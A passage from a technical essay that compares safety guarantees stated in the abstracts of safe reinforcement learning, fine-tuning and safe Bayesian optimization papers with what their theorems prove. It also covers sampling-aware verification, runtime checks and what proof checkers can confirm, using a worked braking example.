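| Alignment collapse | "structurally inevitable" | Gradient flow, three conditions and a short initial interval | Statement of the theorem |
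| SB-TRPO | "provably safe and improving under mild conditions" | Exact gradients and short enough steps | Abstract, limitations paragraph and appendices |

### Four papers from abstract to conclusion

Achiam and colleagues state CPO's guarantee more strongly in some places than in others. The abstract describes it as "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". In the introduction, they write that no existing method for continuous problems guarantees that every policy during learning will satisfy the constraints, and that theirs is the first to do so. This claim omits the word "near", as does the comparison with earlier work.

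"Constrained Policy Optimization", by Achiam and colleagues, describes two updates in its method section. One provably meets the cost limit but takes "too-small steps in practice", so the algorithm, CPO, uses an approximation instead. The proposition about this approximation has "worst-case constraint violation" in its title, and the implementation section adds that approximation errors can push a policy over the limit. Yet the next section says that CPO recomputes its penalty at each update "to exactly enforce constraints". The closing discussion is the most accurate passage, because it says that the guarantee applies to the solution of an optimization problem and that CPO approximates this solution.

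The main text of the CPO paper never puts a number on "near". With the experiments' settings and ε = 1, the bound permits a violation of about 5,630, even though the total cost cannot exceed 200. Readers would have learned more from those two numbers than from all the changes of wording. Eight years later, Wagner and colleagues described CPO as a method that attempts to keep every update within the limit, which is more accurate than the description in the CPO paper's introduction.

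In the abstract and conclusion of the masking paper, Li and colleagues claim the first non-vacuous guarantee for long responses. They call the classical error bound of 1,677 vacuous because the reward cannot exceed 1, but their own best bound in the same example is 4.1, which is also above 1. In the body of the paper, they also describe the result as a 409-fold improvement, which is correct and would have been a fair summary. On a more generous reading, "non-vacuous" means only that the bound falls below 1 when the two policies are close enough. The classical bound does that too, so the word "first" would then be wrong.

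The paper is also generous to the classical bound, which it calls acceptable for control tasks of about 100 steps. For a task of that length with a reward of at most 1, the bound is 0.99 at a divergence of 10⁻⁴ per step, and 99 at a divergence of 0.01, the limit that TRPO uses for its average divergence.

Li and colleagues are much more candid in the remark after their main theorem. They admit that masking cannot make the theorem's requirement hold, which leaves only two "honest roles" for it. It can reveal that the requirement has failed, and it can keep destructive responses out of the gradient.

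They also show that a high acceptance rate does not mean the guarantee nearly holds. Suppose the generating program gives a one-token response a probability of 0.001 and the training program gives it 0.9. The filter would reject only one response in a thousand, but that response has a weight of 900 in the surrogate, so removing it can change the surrogate by 0.9. The paper's conclusion omits this distinction and describes masking as a way to enforce the limit.

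Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, write twice that the loss of safety is "structurally inevitable" under their conditions. Their theorem covers only an initial period of gradient flow, whose length they don't state. It also assumes that the original model's answers match the ideal distribution exactly, an assumption they call idealized and stronger than necessary. The formal statements include these limits, and the introduction restricts the quartic law to early training.

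Springer and colleagues then leave the three conditions out of their broader claims. They end the abstract by describing fragility as an intrinsic property of gradient descent on curved surfaces. In the discussion, they write that they have established this for gradient-based fine-tuning and that current defences are fundamentally insufficient. Their experiments test only the first condition, so they do not show that any real fine-tuning run meets all three. A developer who relied on the abstract might abandon a projection defence that the theorem does not model.

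Two statements in the paper also conflict with other parts of it. According to the text, all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but the table beside it includes two runs that ended slightly below the starting score. The discussion proposes that developers estimate the coupling constant γ before training, although the limitations paragraph describes the necessary curvature analysis as computationally prohibitive.

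Wagner and colleagues distinguish the ideal update from the practical one in SB-TRPO's abstract, and promise only local improvements for the latter. They state in a limitations paragraph that the theorems assume finite problems and exact gradients. In an appendix, they distinguish the approximation new to SB-TRPO, the blending of two steps, from those it shares with older trust-region methods, and report measured errors.

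Another appendix, "Deviations from theory in training curves", describes the deviations by task. On Swimmer velocity, some updates did not immediately lower the cost. On Car circle, policies that had almost reached zero cost temporarily became unsafe again. On Hopper velocity, the reward rose quickly and then slowly declined. Few papers in this field list where their own training runs depart from the theorem.

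Even so, some sentences overstate the result. According to the abstract, the ideal update converges to zero cost, but the theorem proves convergence to the lowest achievable cost, which is zero only if a policy without violations exists. The phrase "provably safe" is also too strong, because the theorem shows only that a short enough step lowers the cost, and a policy with a lower cost can still be dangerous.

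Wagner and colleagues credit the later recovery on Car circle to their approach's guarantees. The ideal update never raises the cost, but the cost rose before that recovery, so the practical update was behaving differently and the convergence theorem cannot explain the recovery. They also treat angles below 90 degrees between the updates and the reward gradient as empirical confirmation of their improvement theorem. Such an angle means that a linear approximation predicts an increase in reward. To confirm the theorem, they would have to measure the true reward before and after the step.

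### Safe Bayesian optimization

Four papers cannot show how common such gaps are, but for one family of algorithms, researchers have compared the implementations with the proof. SafeOpt, which dates from 2015, tunes a system by trial while trying never to test an unsafe setting. Researchers have used it and its variants to tune controllers and deep brain stimulation. The algorithm fits a curve to the noisy measurements so far and draws a band around it:

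estimate ± β·(estimated standard deviation).

The method treats a setting as safe if the bottom of the band is above a safety threshold. The proof needs a β large enough that, with a chosen probability, the band contains the true function at every setting throughout the run. Formulas for such a β include a norm of the unknown function, which measures its size and roughness together.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, to their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the β from the proof with a rule of thumb, which voids the safety guarantee. The reason is similar to the one for CPO. The β from the proof was often so cautious that the algorithm could not explore at all. The original SafeOpt paper did not report its exact settings, so Fiedler and colleagues inferred from its descriptions that it also used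 a rule of thumb.

A band that is likely to contain the true value at any one point can still be unlikely to contain the true values at all points. If the probability is 95% at each of a hundred independent points, the probability that the band contains all hundred values is 0.6%. Neighbouring points on a smooth curve are not independent, so the real figure is higher, but it can still be far below 95%. Fiedler and colleagues show in numerical experiments that such rules of thumb cause practical problems.

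Their first repair, Real-β-SafeOpt, calculates β from a newer, tighter formula. This restores the guarantee only if the engineer knows an upper bound on the norm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that a wrong bound leads to significant violations, and concludes that nobody can currently ensure the practical safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms that rely on such a bound.

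The second repair, LoSBO, bases safety on a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the measurement noise. If a measurement at one setting gives y, the true value at distance d from that setting is at least

y − E − L·d.

With y = 5, E = 0.5, L = 10 and a safety threshold of 3, every setting within 0.15 of the measured one is safe. The band no longer affects safety, so a poor β can only slow the search. L and E can also be wrong, but an engineer can investigate them because they describe how fast the system responds and how noisy the sensor is. In the experiments, LoSBO was safe and found better settings than existing methods on several classes of functions.

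### Surveys and checklists

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) surveyed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machines. The survey covered work in control, formal verification and run-time safety, and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Safety was the most common guarantee, but it often held only from certain starting states. The most common assumptions were about the mathematical model. Papers often left assumptions about sensing and perception vague, and rarely stated those about neural networks explicitly.

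The survey has one category for timing, which includes sampling, and another for the regularity of neural networks, which includes Lipschitz constants. Most step-size conditions in safety proofs depend on these assumptions. The share of papers in each category describes only this collection, because the researchers chose papers for variety and left out real-time scheduling, which is mostly about timing. They recorded what each paper assumed but did not check whether its experiments met the assumptions. Neither the survey nor the work on SafeOpt measures how often safe-learning papers run an algorithm outside the conditions of its theorem, or how often abstracts omit those conditions.

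The survey requires an assumption to be falsifiable, so it excludes statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably". By this standard, "the step is sufficiently small" is a poor assumption unless the theorem specifies how small. Without a bound, no measurement of the learning rate could show that a training run violates it.

Conference checklists cover part of the problem. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has for several years asked authors whether they state all the assumptions and give a complete proof for each theoretical result. It also asks whether the abstract and introduction match the paper's scope. The first question would have changed little in the four papers above, because their theorems list assumptions. The second is more relevant, but authors answer it by judging their own wording.

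SB-TRPO's reproducibility statement, for example, directs readers to the experimental set-up, the code and the complete proofs, but doesn't cover whether the training runs met the theorems' conditions. Asking authors which conditions they measured in their experiments, and what values they found, would be more useful.

### A sampling period inside the theorem

Engineers who verify hybrid systems avoid part of the problem by including the sampling period in the model. A hybrid system combines continuous motion with decisions at separate moments, like a car whose computer chooses an acceleration several times a second. In KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for such systems, a symbol in the model can stand for the longest time between decisions, and the theorem then holds for every sampling period up to that length.

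Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at speed v. It can accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B, and its computer makes a decision at least once every T seconds. If the car accelerates for a full period, it travels vT + ½AT² and reaches the speed v + AT. To stop from that speed, it needs another (v + AT)²/(2B). The computer may therefore choose acceleration only if the distance to the obstacle is at least

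vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)²/(2B).

At 10 metres per second, with A = 2 and B = 5 metres per second squared, the required distance depends on T as follows:

| Longest time between decisions | Distance needed to accelerate safely |
|---|---|
| 0 (continuous control) | 10.0 m |
| 0.1 s | 11.4 m |
| 0.5 s | 17.4 m |
| 1 s | 25.4 m |

The first row gives the answer from a continuous-time proof, and the difference between it and each later row is due to slower decisions. The formula solves the equations of motion exactly, so it leaves out no remainder term. It also holds for any policy that proposes the acceleration, so a neural network can drive the car as long as the rule can override it. The method is harder to apply to machines whose equations have no simple solution.

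A formula that contains the step size is useful only if someone evaluates it at the experiment's settings. Brunke and colleagues did this for their two-barrier filter, so readers know that the theorem does not cover the simulation at 100 updates a second. Li and colleagues evaluated the masking bounds at a divergence of 10⁻⁴ but trained with a threshold of 0.05, 500 times larger. They deserve credit for reporting the bound's value of 4.1, because few readers would otherwise have noticed that it exceeds the largest possible reward.

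### Checking the assumptions while the system runs

A machine can monitor some of a theorem's assumptions during operation. The car's computer can time its own decisions and brake if one comes late. It can also compare its actual deceleration with B, but only while it is braking, when it may be too late to correct the estimate.

The acceptance rate in trust region masking is a check of this kind for training. It can show that the theorem's requirement is not met, but it can never fully confirm that it is, because the requirement covers every text the model could write and the program checks only a sample. If the filter accepts all of 500 responses, the true rejection rate could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence. By the argument in the candid remark, even a rate that low does not guarantee a small error.

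Checks during operation must be fast, and fast checks tend to be too cautious. Reachability analysis, for example, calculates a region that contains every state a system could reach from its current one. A fast calculation makes this region too large, so it may overlap an obstacle that the system would miss.

*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) includes the reachability calculation in the training loss, so the policy learns to behave in ways that even a check requiring little compute can verify. In numerical experiments with models of a quadrotor and a unicycle, the resulting policies met requirements to reach a goal, avoid obstacles and stay within a set. This kind of check still relies on a model of the machine, so the operator also needs a way to notice when the machine stops behaving like the model.

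### What a proof checker confirms

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin write the link between a proof and a machine as an implication with two premises. If the model has a property, and the assumptions connecting the model to the machine are true, then the machine has the property too. A proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, can confirm the first premise. Confirming the second requires measuring brakes, clocks and training runs.

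Confirming the first premise is still useful, because published safety proofs contain errors of this type. An early version of the theorem on control barrier functions lacked a condition on the gradient. Brunke and colleagues' corollary about compact safe sets omits a condition it needs. The proof of the quartic law drops a remainder that can be larger than the term it keeps. A proof checker would have rejected all three until someone supplied the missing condition or argument. The bound on CPO's violations is correct, so a proof checker would accept it regardless of the trust-region size used in training.

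The car example has the same limitation. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 4 metres per second squared instead of 5. With decisions every 0.1 seconds, the car must now be at least 14.0 metres from the obstacle to accelerate safely, but its computer still lets it accelerate at 11.4 metres. The car can hit the obstacle even though a proof checker would still accept the proof.
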